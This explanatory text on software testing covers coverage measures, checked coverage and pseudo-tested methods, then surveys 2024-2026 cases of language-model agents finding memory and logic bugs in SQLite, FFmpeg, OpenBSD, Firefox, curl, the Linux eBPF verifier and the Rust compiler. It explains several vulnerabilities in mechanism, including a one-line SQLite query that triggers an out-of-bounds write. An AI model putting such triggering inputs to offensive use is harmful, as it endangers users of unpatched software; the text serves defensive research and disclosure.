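### Which claims hold up

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, tests chosen by coverage caught more real bugs than the same number of tests chosen at random. This contradicts the popular reading of the 2014 result, that coverage is merely a stand-in for the number of tests.

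The advice against coverage targets holds up better, because a suite can lose much of its ability to catch bugs without losing any coverage. Chen and colleagues also took suites that caught a bug and removed tests while keeping coverage the same. The smaller suites were often much less likely to catch the bug. When they instead removed tests while making sure the suites still caught the same planted faults, the smaller suites mostly kept their ability to catch the real bug.

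Both sides found little benefit in more complicated criteria. Inozemtseva and Holmes found that statement, branch and modified condition coverage ranked test suites in nearly the same order. Gopinath and colleagues got the best predictions from statement coverage, the simplest criterion. *Guidelines for Coverage-Based Comparisons of Non-Adequate Test Suites* reported that newer criteria generally did no better than branch coverage on realistic suites.

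Inozemtseva and Holmes also suggested that aviation's MC/DC requirement may increase costs without necessarily improving quality. Their data are weak evidence for this because the aviation standard requires complete MC/DC coverage, and even the programs' full suites reached only 9% to 70% modified condition coverage, a closely related measure. Some earlier studies had found that coverage starts to matter only at very high levels, which few of the random suites reached.

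### Counting only the code that a test checks

Ordinary coverage counts a line as soon as it runs, even if no assertion depends on what it did. Schuler and Zeller (2011), in *Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage*, proposed counting only the statements that influence a value the test checks. A tool finds them by tracing backwards through the run from each assertion to the statements that helped produce the checked value.

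Here is a simplified version of the subscription account from Du and colleagues' study, including the planted fault:

```
balance = balance - price
member = (balance > 0)
return balance
```

The second line should use `>=`, so that a customer who spends the whole balance on a membership still gets it. The test starts with a balance of 10, charges 10 and asserts that the function returns 0. It runs all three lines, so statement coverage is 100%. But only the first and third lines affect the returned balance, so checked coverage is 67%. Adding an assertion about `member` would raise checked coverage to 100% and expose the fault by making the test fail.

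In experiments on seven open-source projects, Schuler and Zeller found that checked coverage reliably indicated oracle quality and was more sensitive than mutation testing. It is also much less demanding to measure.

### Functions that a developer could delete

A cruder form of mutation testing deletes everything inside a function, substitutes a fixed return value if the function needs one, and runs the tests again. It introduces one or a few very large faults per function instead of many small ones. If tests run a function but none of them fails after its contents are deleted, the function is called a pseudo-tested method ("method" is the usual word for a function in Java).

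Suppose the line that sets `member` were in its own function. The test above would run that function, and a coverage report would mark it as tested. But the test checks only the balance, so it would still pass if a developer deleted the function's contents.

The risk depends on how the tests use the code. A unit test calls one small part of a program and usually checks what that part returns. A system test runs the whole program, so it can reach high coverage by executing thousands of functions while checking only a single result. Tests are also more likely to catch faults in code they call directly than in code they reach only through other code.

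Pseudo-tested methods are easier for developers to act on than a low mutation score, because each one is a specific function whose effects no test checks. Some are harmless, such as a function that only writes to a log, but others, like the one that sets `member`, need an assertion.

*State Field Coverage* (2025), a paper on measuring oracle quality, distinguishes oracles that are too weak from oracles that misrepresent what the developer intended. Checked coverage and checks for pseudo-tested methods can expose only the first kind. A test that wrongly asserted that the patched web-server function should return 10 would still do well on both measures and on mutation score.

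They can also miss faults that no test triggers. For example, a test that calls the original web-server function with a padding of 7 and has a correct assertion doesn't trigger the fault, even though it achieves full checked coverage and the function isn't pseudo-tested.

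## Language models find memory bugs in heavily fuzzed code, 2024 to 2026

A fuzzer looks for bugs by running a program on millions of inputs. Since 2024, language models have found many bugs that fuzzing had not triggered, by reading the code and working out what the input has to contain. Some were decades old, and one was in a line of code that testing tools had run five million times.

### From reading code to a crash

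The models work as agents, which means they take many steps by themselves and use tools such as a code browser and a debugger. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic searched for bugs with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it announced in April 2026 and at first shared only with selected partners. The prompt is little more than a request to find a vulnerability in the program. The model then works in a loop:

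1. **Read** the source code.
2. **Form a hypothesis** about where and how it could fail.
3. **Build an input** that should cause the failure.
4. **Run** the program on that input, with a debugger or extra logging if needed.
5. **Check the result.** A crash or a sanitizer report confirms the hypothesis. Otherwise the model revises it or gives up on it.

A fuzzer does the last three steps too, thousands of times a second, but it skips the first two.

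Anthropic ran many copies of the model at once and gave each one a different file so they wouldn't all find the same bug. To decide where to start, the model rated every file from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes data from the internet might get a 5. At the end, another copy read each bug report and filtered out bugs that were real but trivial.

Language models' bug reports are much more reliable when the models can run the program. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to find bugs just by reading code, but got too many false alarms to use the method widely. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that the ability to create and run tests completely changed this. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were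 real.

### A one-line query that fuzzers missed

Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, developed an AI agent called Big Sleep with Google DeepMind. In October 2024, the agent found a memory bug in the database engine SQLite. Project Zero believes this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory bug in widely used software.

The team gave the agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a recent change to SQLite and asked it to look for related problems that might remain. Similar bugs often exist elsewhere in the code, because a programmer who makes a mistake in one place may make it in another.

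The fault concerns how SQLite marks query conditions on the rowid, a row number built into every row. When SQLite plans a query, it lists the query's conditions and records which column each one applies to, counting from 0. The rowid isn't an ordinary column, so SQLite records −1 for a condition on it. Any code that reads the column number has to handle −1 separately.

One function didn't. It belongs to `generate_series`, an extension that produces a series of numbers as if they were rows in a table. The function subtracts 1 from the column number and uses the result as a position in an array. Columns 1, 2 and 3 give positions 0, 1 and 2, but −1 gives −2, which is before the start of the array. A short query is enough to cause this:

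`SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;`

The version the agent tested asserted that the position must be from 0 to 2, so the program stopped there. Release versions leave out such assertions, and without this one, the function overwrote part of a neighbouring variable in Project Zero's tests. SQLite's developers fixed the bug on the day they received the report, before it reached an official release.

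The agent reached this query partly by trial and error. It began with a vague suspicion about a different part of the code and adapted a test from the recent change, but the test failed because it needed a missing module. The agent then looked for another table to use and picked `generate_series`. Its next attempts led to a crash, though from a slightly different problem than the one it had been looking for. It worked out the role of −1 only after that crash, and then wrote the query above.

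Existing fuzzing had missed the bug because it never reached the faulty code. The OSS-Fuzz harness left out the `generate_series` extension, and another harness contained an older version of the function that didn't have the bug.

To give AFL a fair chance, Project Zero then ran it on the same program the agent had tested, with sample inputs that included the words `generate_series` and `rowid`. After 150 CPU-hours, AFL still hadn't found the bug. Adding the words to its dictionary didn't solve the problem either, and AFL seemed able to find the bug quickly only if a sample was already very close to the crashing query. In this trial AFL probably ran the faulty line without putting the program into an incorrect state, so the "infect" condition failed. Coverage was a poor guide because a query condition on column 1 and one on the rowid both lead to that line.

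AFL isn't well suited to SQL, since most random changes to a query make it invalid. The team thought a fuzzer designed for SQLite would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

A later case in matklad's *Finding Bugs* (2026) supports the same conclusion. A generic fuzzer had missed a bug in Rust's library for regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. The pattern `.abb|b` matches either any character followed by "abb" or a single "b". Given the text "zabb", the library returned only "b", although the whole text matches. matklad wrote a small fuzzer for this library, with an oracle for the correct answer, and it found that bug and another one. matklad admits this is weak evidence, because it is easier to write a fuzzer for a bug you already know about.

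### Slice number 65,535

Mythos Preview's best-known find is in FFmpeg, a library that a large share of the world's video software relies on. The bug is in the code for H.264, a common video format. An H.264 frame is a grid of 16-by-16-pixel blocks, which are grouped into slices. When FFmpeg smooths the edge of a block, it sometimes uses pixels from the neighboring block, but only if both blocks are in the same slice.

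To check this, FFmpeg keeps a table with the slice number of every block. It first fills the whole table with the number 65,535, which means "no slice here". The table also has entries just outside the picture, and these keep that value. The check is then a simple comparison:

`same slice = (number stored for the neighbour == number of this slice)`

Real videos have a few slices per frame, so the comparison works. But FFmpeg sets no limit on the slice number. If a frame has 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last one is number 65,535. For a block at the edge of the picture in that slice, FFmpeg reads the entry outside the picture, which is also 65,535, and treats it as a neighbour in the same slice. It then writes outside its memory and crashes.

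The code began using 65,535 as a marker in 2003, and a reorganisation in 2010 turned this into a vulnerability. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the vulnerable line of code five million times without catching the problem.

This was an untriggered fault. All five million runs met the reach condition, but the comparison gave the right answer every time, so none met the infect condition. A better oracle would have found nothing in those runs. If any of them had included slice 65,535, an ordinary crash oracle could have caught the bug.

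FFmpeg counts the slices itself, so a fuzzer can't set the count by writing 65,535 into the file, even though fuzzers often insert special values like this one, the largest 16-bit number. The fuzzer has to build a frame with 65,536 slices, and AFL's usual limit of 1 megabyte per input would leave only 16 bytes for each. AFL's feedback wouldn't help it reach that number either. The highest bucket starts at 128 repeats, so AFL wouldn't favor a frame with 60,000 slices over one with 200.

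The bug is easier to find by reading the code. The table stores 16-bit numbers, one of which has a special meaning, and the slice counter can go past the 16-bit range. A reader would naturally ask what happens when the counter reaches the special value.

The bug isn't among the most dangerous, and Carlini and colleagues think an attacker would struggle to exploit it. They found it and several other FFmpeg vulnerabilities in several hundred runs, which cost about $10,000 in total.

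### Before two o'clock and after four

Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. The bug is in OpenBSD's code for TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic uses to make sure data arrives complete.

TCP numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiver reports which ones have arrived. In 1998 OpenBSD added an option that lets the receiver report separate ranges. If the sender has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the receiver has 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the report shows that only 11 to 14 are missing. OpenBSD keeps a list of these missing ranges, or holes. When a new report arrives, OpenBSD deletes any holes that have been filled and adds any new hole to the end of the list.

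OpenBSD crashes if a single range deletes the only hole and also adds a new one, because it tries to attach the new hole to the one it has just deleted. The range would have to start at or before the beginning of the hole and also after the highest byte that the receiver has reported so far. No ordinary number could meet both conditions, because the hole comes before that byte.

But TCP's sequence numbers start again from zero after reaching the 32-bit limit, like the hours on a clock. To decide which of two numbers comes first, OpenBSD effectively goes the shorter way round the clock. Suppose the hole starts at two o'clock and the highest reported byte is at four. Nine o'clock is five hours before two and five hours after four, so it counts as both before the hole and after the highest reported byte, and passes both tests.

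The numbers in genuine reports are always close together, so this doesn't happen in normal traffic. OpenBSD should have rejected a range that started so far away, but it checked only the end of the range.

Ordinary TCP traffic runs this code constantly, so the reach condition was met. The infect condition was not, because nobody had tried a starting point far enough away. Full branch coverage wouldn't have required such a test, since normal traffic both deletes holes and adds them. Only path coverage would have required a test that did both in one pass, and a tester who saw that path would probably have dismissed it as impossible. The underlying mistake was a missing check, as it was in the web address decoder that ran past the end of its string.

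Carlini and colleagues ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and got several dozen other findings. The run that found this bug cost less than $50, but they couldn't have known in advance which run would find it.

### 271 bugs in Firefox

Carlini and colleagues also measured how often their models find such bugs by running them once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the two least severe categories, while Opus 4.6 produced around 250 to 275.

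Firefox 150, released in April 2026, included fixes for 271 security bugs that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. The total was over ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. According to the same update, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, examined 1,752 reported bugs in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and 90.6% were real.

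Mozilla built its system on its existing fuzzing infrastructure. Many virtual machines work in parallel, each searching one file, and other tools remove duplicates and track repairs. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

Mozilla has published 12 of its recent bug reports, one of which concerns tables on web pages. Setting `rowspan=0` on a table cell makes it extend over all the remaining rows in its section. Firefox stores the number of rows in a 16-bit field and normally limits the number to fit. With `rowspan=0`, a page could bypass the limit by adding more than 65,535 rows, which made the field overflow. An extremely small test triggers the overflow, but fuzzers had missed the bug for years. They had probably run the code many times with small tables, so the infect condition had failed, much as it had in FFmpeg.

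Another bug, 20 years old, was in Firefox's handling of XSLT, a language for converting documents from one format to another. Looking up an item could start a second lookup. If the second lookup made Firefox enlarge its table of items, Firefox released the old table's memory while the first lookup was still using it. A test without nested lookups would run the same code without triggering the bug.

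Other bugs were in places that are hard for automated tests to reach. One bug appears when a malicious DNS server, which translates website names into addresses, makes Firefox switch from one network protocol to another. The model imitated the server by intercepting the system functions that Firefox uses to contact it. Another bug requires a person to choose a colour from a pop-up window, so the model altered the window to simulate the choice.

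In one report that involved no crash, Firefox's most trusted process would open a wallpaper image sent by a less trusted process. Opening a normal image this way causes no memory error. To find the problem, the model had to infer which parts of the browser should trust which inputs, so this is closer to a logic bug.

The table shows where testing fell short in each case. Some entries are inferences, because only the FFmpeg bug comes with a count of how often tests ran the faulty line.

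| Bug | What earlier tests did | Condition that failed |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite, with the existing harnesses | Never ran the faulty function | Reach |
| SQLite, in the 150-hour trial | Probably ran it, but without a rowid condition | Infect |
| FFmpeg | Ran the line five million times, but never with slice 65,535 | Infect |
| OpenBSD | Ran the code, but never with a distant starting point | Infect |
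| Firefox table rows | Probably ran the code, but only with smaller tables | Infect |
| Firefox DNS reply | Probably never imitated such a server | Reach |
| Firefox wallpaper | Had no oracle for misplaced trust | Reveal |

Infect is the most common entry, and reveal appears only once, largely because the researchers searched mainly for memory errors. Crash oracles and sanitizers already recognise these errors, so the search was unlikely to find many bugs that had been missed only because of a weak oracle.

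Fuzzing and other methods also kept finding bugs in Firefox. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026. Besides the 271, outside researchers reported 41, and Mozilla found the other 111 itself. Techniques such as fuzzing found 37 of those 111, more than the 20 to 30 security bugs from all sources that Mozilla typically fixed each month in 2025.

Mozilla wrote in an announcement, quoted in LWN's *Firefox*, that it had found no category or complexity of vulnerability that humans can find but Mythos Preview can't. This compares the model with people, but comparing models with fuzzers requires running both on the same code.

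### Big Sleep and Fuzzilli on the same code

Groß made that comparison in October 2026, using V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The comparison also tests the Big Sleep team's 2024 prediction about specialised fuzzers, because Google fuzzes V8 with Fuzzilli, which is designed specifically for JavaScript engines.

Both systems look for bugs in newly added code. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines and usually starts testing a change within a few hours. Big Sleep runs once a day, reviews the latest changes and writes a test for each bug it finds. Both send their results to the same Google service, which sorts the crashes and files reports in Chrome's bug tracker.

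Groß counted the reports from April to September 2026. The leader depends on which reports count:

| Reports | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 441 | 316 |
| Labelled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix | 45 | 37 |

Many of Big Sleep's early reports described configuration problems. For example, a mechanism for blocking unsafe settings did not yet work properly. These problems were real but had little effect on security, so the second row excludes them.

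Fuzzilli's total contained many duplicates. One of its reports, from 11 May, was closed automatically the same day without an engineer working on it. It was probably a second report of a known bug, with a slightly different crash, and was resolved by the fix for the first. To exclude such cases, Groß counted only reports that were mentioned in at least one fix and had not been marked as duplicates or intended behaviour. About a fifth of Fuzzilli's vulnerability reports and almost half of Big Sleep's met these criteria.

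Groß calls the final result roughly a tie, with a small advantage for Big Sleep. So the 2024 prediction was nearly right, even though Big Sleep had improved a great deal since.

If the 25% overlap is a share of all distinct vulnerabilities, both systems found about 16 of the same ones, Big Sleep alone found another 29, and Fuzzilli alone found another 21.

That figure comes from the bug tracker and is probably too low, because an engineer may fix a bug that one system reports before the other can find it. The estimate of roughly 60% comes from separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, in which Groß tested how many both approaches could have found.

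The first figure describes what happened in practice and the second describes what each approach is capable of. Groß recommends using both approaches.

*From Coverage to Causes* (Ganguly and Menzies, 2025) notes that coverage-guided fuzzers for JavaScript engines often ignore an input that triggers a vulnerability if it doesn't increase coverage. In a talk about Fuzzilli, Groß and Smith said that concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of tasks that run at once, remain hard to find through fuzzing.

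The comparison covers only one program, one fuzzer and one agent, and it mostly concerns new bugs rather than decades-old ones like those in FFmpeg and OpenBSD. It also doesn't show which approach is cheaper, because Google hasn't tuned either system to find bugs at the lowest cost.

### Models and fuzzers in one system

Another option is to build a fuzzer into the model's loop. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for any project in OSS-Fuzz. The system counts a piece of code as vulnerable only if some input makes the program crash there every time, so every bug it reports comes with a repeatable test.

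Models first divide the program into features, such as reading a particular type of file, and then examine one function at a time. When given several at once, they tend to focus on some and overlook others. For each possible bug, a model writes a short description of the code and the suspected mistake. It identifies the location by landmarks such as "the else branch after this check", because models often get line numbers wrong.

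A second model discards suspected bugs that it classifies as definitely wrong. A third writes a small program for each remaining one to generate test inputs. If an input doesn't cause a crash, a fuzzer starts making variations of it while the model prepares its next attempt. Another fuzzer runs in the background throughout, using sample inputs that the models have written. Some of those samples are based on the discarded suspicions, in case one was right. In the tests, this led to one bug that the second model had discarded.

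In a test by Sheng and colleagues, the system found 36 of 40 vulnerabilities in 12 projects from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a 2025 contest organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The contest's winner, Team Atlanta, had found 29, but the comparison favours the system because Sheng and colleagues told it which harness and sanitizer to use for each vulnerability, while the contest teams had to try every combination. Claude Code, a general coding agent, found 26 with the same information and up to two hours of human guidance per challenge.

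They then removed parts of the system one at a time. The last column counts 12 vulnerabilities that they considered especially hard.

| Version of the system | Found, out of 40 | Hard ones found, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 36 | 9 |
| Without the background fuzzer | 35 | 8 |
| Without tools for observing the running program | 28 | 1 |
| Without the fuzzer that works on each suspicion | 19 | 0 |

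The fuzzer in the last row also runs the inputs that the model writes, so removing it leaves the background fuzzer to do nearly all the searching. The background fuzzer still found almost half the vulnerabilities, typically within two minutes, but none of the hard ones. Removing the background fuzzer instead reduced the number of vulnerabilities found by only one, but nearly doubled the time successful searches took.

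One hard case shows why observing the program matters. The code used the seconds in a timestamp to index an array with positions 0 to 59. Clocks occasionally add a leap second, numbered 60, which falls outside the array. But an earlier check let through only some leap seconds, all from the past. After about 40 attempts, the model saw from a trace that its inputs weren't reaching the faulty function. It then tried historical leap seconds one at a time until one worked.

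Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* also reports seven vulnerabilities in the team's benchmark that turned up only when its agents and fuzzer worked together. For example, an agent can build a valid ZIP archive with a suspicious file inside, while a fuzzer can try millions of small variations a second.

Models can also extend fuzzing to code that no harness reaches. Sheng and colleagues describe a library that converts text between two Unicode formats. Its existing harness called only the standard conversion function, which always allocates enough memory for the result. A second function, which uses memory supplied by the caller, wrote part of the result before checking that there was room. FuzzingBrain V2 wrote a harness that gave this function very little memory, and confirmed the bug within 12 minutes.

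In November 2024, Google (2024) reported that fuzzing with harnesses written by language models had found 26 new vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects. In cJSON, a library for reading JSON, a new harness exposed a bug in a function that a human-written harness was already testing. Google's explanation is that the same lines can behave differently under different settings, which line coverage doesn't measure.

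On real projects, FuzzingBrain V2 found 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 projects. The projects' maintainers had confirmed 26 of them and fixed 23 by the time of the paper. (Its abstract gives different totals, of 29 vulnerabilities in 12 projects.)

The system shares some weaknesses with ordinary fuzzing. It looks only for bugs that a single input can trigger, so it can't find one that needs a first message to corrupt the program's state and a second to cause the crash. An easy bug can also hide a deeper one, since the system may stop searching once it finds a crash.

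One model can also miss many bugs that another finds. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes an example in radare2, a tool of over a million lines of code for analysing compiled programs. Its main developer, pancake, had fuzzed it for years with memory checkers, and earlier in 2026 had fixed everything that an OpenAI bug-finding service reported. In the autumn, Anthropic's scanner sent 372 more reports, each with a test that reproduced the problem, and pancake found no false alarms among them.

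## Logic bugs and the model as judge, 2025 and 2026

A crash or a sanitizer report confirmed most of the bugs that language models found in Firefox and FFmpeg. A logic bug usually causes neither. The program keeps running and does something it normally does, but for the wrong person or at the wrong time. Here is an invented login check with a bug of this kind:

```
n = length of the submitted password
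if the first n characters of the stored password == the submitted password:
    log the user in
```

The right password works and most wrong ones fail. But an empty password matches the first 0 characters of any password, so anyone can log in by leaving the field blank. A fuzzer would try an empty password almost at once. That test would reach the fault, put the program in a wrong state and carry the error to the output, because the server would show a stranger someone else's account.

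A crash oracle would still pass the test, because logging people in is normal behavior for the server. Whether showing a page is correct or a security breach depends on a rule about which visitors may see it.

*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) separates universal properties that every program should have, such as memory safety, from arbitrary properties specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". A sanitizer can check a universal property, but for an arbitrary one someone has to work out the rule first. Testers sometimes build an oracle for a single important rule. *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* (Drescher, 2026), a talk about fuzzing the browser mechanism that isolates websites, gives an example.

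A language model can suggest rules for how any code it reads should behave. But the same model then judges whether the code follows those rules, usually without a crash to confirm the bugs it reports.

### Comparing curl with its protocols

In the autumn of 2025, two security researchers sent the curl project more than 400 suspected bugs that AI code analysers had found. The project already used strict compiler warnings, several conventional analysers and OSS-Fuzz. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes some of the reports in *A new breed of analyzers*.

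One bug involved telnet, an old protocol for logging in to remote computers. Telnet sends data and commands in the same stream, and byte 255 marks the start of a command, so a program has to send 255 twice to include it as ordinary data. When curl sent a server information about the user's terminal, it copied in user-supplied values without doubling any 255s. If a value contained 255 followed by 240, curl would run normally, but the server would read the pair as the command that ends the message and misinterpret whatever came next.

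Another report concerned TFTP, a protocol that sends a file in numbered blocks. The client should accept blocks only from the address and port that first answered. curl instead updated the server's address with every packet, without checking that it matched. An attacker who could send packets to the client could therefore supply a block with the next expected number, and curl would save it as part of the file and continue the transfer with the attacker. The download would finish without an error, so a crash oracle would miss this bug too.

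Curl's code didn't contain either rule, so the analyser had to detect the violations using knowledge of how telnet and TFTP are supposed to work.

A third report shows that finding a contradiction doesn't establish which side is wrong, just as a disagreement between two compilers doesn't show which one has the bug. The comment above one of curl's functions said that the function stores its result in an argument "if one is provided", but the code wrote to that argument every time, so leaving it out would cause a crash. The analyser reported a bug in the code, but the developers decided that the argument was required and corrected the comment. Stenberg warns that outdated comments can also lead the tool to report bugs that don't exist.

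The first list contained over 200 suspected problems and led to about 50 fixes. The rest were false positives, points the developers disagreed on, and many minor issues they didn't think were worth changing. Stenberg thinks the tool found so much partly because it reads source code without compiling it. Conventional analysers need a working build, and curl has too many combinations of settings, platforms and libraries to build them all, so some of these bugs were in code that other tools had barely examined.

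### Four ways to look for a broken rule

Anthropic compared four ways of finding logic bugs with language models in its December 2026 study:

- **Agentic code review:** the model reads the source code and looks for flaws.
- **Informal correctness proofs:** the model tries to argue that the code always obeys a rule. If the argument fails at some step, that step points to a possible bug. No proof checker is involved.
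- **Fuzzing with a model's help:** a fuzzer generates the inputs, and the model writes checks for the rule.
- **Symbolic execution directed by a model:** an engine treats the program's inputs as unknowns, like x in algebra, and tries to work out which values would break the rule.

The test described in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) used 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed. Nine were in the SQLite database, eight in the image library image-png, and four in the compression libraries zstd and Brotli. The model received the source code from before the fix and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. It got credit for a bug if one of those inputs produced different results in the fixed and unfixed versions. Each method had three runs per bug.

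The model had to work out the rule from the code in the blind trials, while the researchers supplied it in the informed trials. The table shows the results for Claude Mythos 5.

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13, of which the engine confirmed 2 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

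Supplying the rule raised the score for informal proofs from 8 to 21 out of 21. Given the rule, the model nearly always found the violation and an input to demonstrate it with either of the two methods that rely on reading, so the hard part for those methods was working out what the code should do.

Fuzzing found only one bug even with the rule. Someone still has to turn the rule into a check that a computer can run, and the fuzzer still has to produce an input that breaks it, and either step can fail. The model found all 13 of the bugs listed for symbolic execution in the table by reading the code beforehand, so the symbolic execution engine contributed little. The simplest methods probably did best because the model's main strength is inferring what code is for, and the more elaborate methods add steps that can miss a bug the model has already noticed.

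The grading treats a successful input as proof that the model understood the bug, although one input in a thousand might succeed by luck. It also needs a patched version for comparison, so it can't confirm a new bug.

Newer models did much better at blind code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five, Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may come from memory, because the bugs became public between 2016 and 2026 and reports of them may have been in the training data. The researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it the code, and the newer models recalled some of them, according to Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*.

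The models can't have remembered all the bugs they found. While searching the old versions, they also found 316 bugs outside the set of 21. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of these, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127.

### New bugs in macOS, Caliptra, Linux and Rust

Anthropic then used the two reading methods on current software. Code review found a bug in a macOS helper program that Finder uses to manage files. The helper runs with full control of the computer, so any local user could exploit the bug to change who owned system files and then take over the machine. Apple has fixed the bug, which it described as a race condition, meaning that the result depends on the timing of two operations. The attack doesn't corrupt memory, so Apple's newer hardware memory protections don't stop it.

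Code review also found a bug in Caliptra, an open-source hardware design that checks a chip's firmware before the chip runs it. An attacker could replace the firmware after it was checked but before it was loaded. The check would succeed and the replaced firmware would load without a crash, so a crash oracle would miss the bug.

The informal proofs revealed more than 100 bugs in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier. eBPF lets users run small programs inside the kernel, and the verifier is supposed to reject any that could access memory they shouldn't. One of the bugs had been there since 2020. The verifier had correctly determined that a certain pointer could never be zero, but wrongly applied this to a comparison that looked at only its lower 32 bits. Those bits can all be zero even when the full 64-bit address isn't, as with 4,294,967,296, so the verifier could rule out a branch that the program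 might take and miss a dangerous memory access there. An attacker could use this to gain greater control of the computer.

The same method found several dozen bugs in the compiler for Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors in ordinary code. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, describes a five-line program that compiles despite containing such an error. The program starts to use an array element, then releases that element's memory while still calculating its position. The compiler should reject such programs, but it had accepted them since April 2019.

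An existing tool could confirm the model's verdict on the Rust bug. Rust's rule covers every program written in its safe part, so one counterexample is enough to show a violation, and a checker called Miri reports that the five-line program uses freed memory. Nicholas Carlini, who found the bug with a model, still asked Rust developers to verify it before he reported it, because he isn't a Rust expert. He has also held back other candidates until someone can check them. A memory checker couldn't have confirmed the macOS and Caliptra bugs, because they concern who may do what, and when.

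### The cost of losing the crash oracle

In October 2026 curl joined OSS-Scanner, a service inspired by OSS-Fuzz in which Anthropic's models search open-source projects for security problems. On 5 November the project received 45 reported vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
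- 3 weren't bugs.
- 1 was backwards. It recommended replacing curl's correct code with a version that would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about.

By contrast, all 112 sanitizer-checked bugs that Anthropic had sent Mozilla were real. The difference is smaller than 5 out of 45 suggests, because the two figures measure different things. Of the 45 curl reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, and most of the scanner's errors were about how serious the problems were.

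The reports came with reproducers, tests that trigger the reported behaviour. A reproducer can show that curl does something, but not that the behaviour is wrong or would help an attacker. When the bug is a write past the end of a buffer, a sanitizer can at least confirm that the behaviour is wrong, but for most of these reports the maintainers had to decide that themselves.

They had also recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which lowered the scanner's score. But 80% of the scanner's reports were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of all vulnerability reports to curl earlier in the year. Stenberg also complains that the scanner's reports are too long and notes that they describe problems no user had run into. If future reports are as trivial, curl may leave the programme.

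An earlier scan gave a similar result. In May 2026 someone with access to Mythos used it to analyse curl's 178,000 lines of code, and the model listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg reports that the security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Three described limitations already in curl's documentation, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The model had rechecked each finding against the source code before calling it confirmed, but the recheck relied only on the model's own judgement.

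The project couldn't solve this by accepting only reports of memory errors. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language such as Rust would probably have prevented only 14 (17%) of the 81 vulnerabilities the project had confirmed in 2026 by then.

This is only a rough guide to what a sanitizer would miss, for three reasons. A sanitizer detects only errors that occur during a run, while a memory-safe language prevents them whether or not a test triggers them, so a sanitizer might have missed some of the 14. Some of the 67 may involve leaks, hangs or crashes, which existing tools can detect and Rust doesn't always prevent. And years of testing with fuzzers and sanitizers have presumably removed many of curl's memory errors, so such errors would probably make up a larger share in a less tested C program.

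### Turning the model's rule into a test

Testers can get better evidence by having the model write its rule as a program. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that reads a function's name, documentation and comments, and infers a property that its results should always have. The agent then writes a test for that property, and a tool called Hypothesis searches for inputs that break it. If the test fails, the agent assesses whether the function or the test is at fault before reporting a bug.

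For example, NumPy, a popular mathematics library, has a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which contains only positive numbers. The agent tested whether the results were always positive and found some negative ones. The cause was a rounding problem, which NumPy has since fixed. In another library, a function that should split a dictionary into pieces kept returning the first piece. The agent caught this by checking whether the pieces added up to the original.

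A failed test proves that the function broke the agent's rule, but the rule may be wrong. For example, the agent expected a calendar library's Easter function to always return a Sunday, because Easter is always on a Sunday. The function sometimes returned other days, but the library's maintainers replied that these results were intended and came from a difference between calendar systems.

The agent, using Claude Opus 4.1, produced 984 bug reports on more than 100 Python packages. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 of the reports and found that 56% described real bugs, but only 32% described real bugs worth reporting. They then had the model score every report. Of the top-scoring reports, 86% described real bugs and 81% described real bugs worth reporting, so the model could rank its own reports quite well. Ranking saves reviewers time, but they may miss real bugs that score badly.

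### Right verdict, wrong reason

Maintainers also need to know why the code is wrong, so they can fix it. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, give a simplified example, roughly as follows:

```
cache_remove(cache, key)      // removes entry e
e.refs = e.refs - 1
if e.refs == 0:
    free e.name
    free e
    write e.name to the log
```

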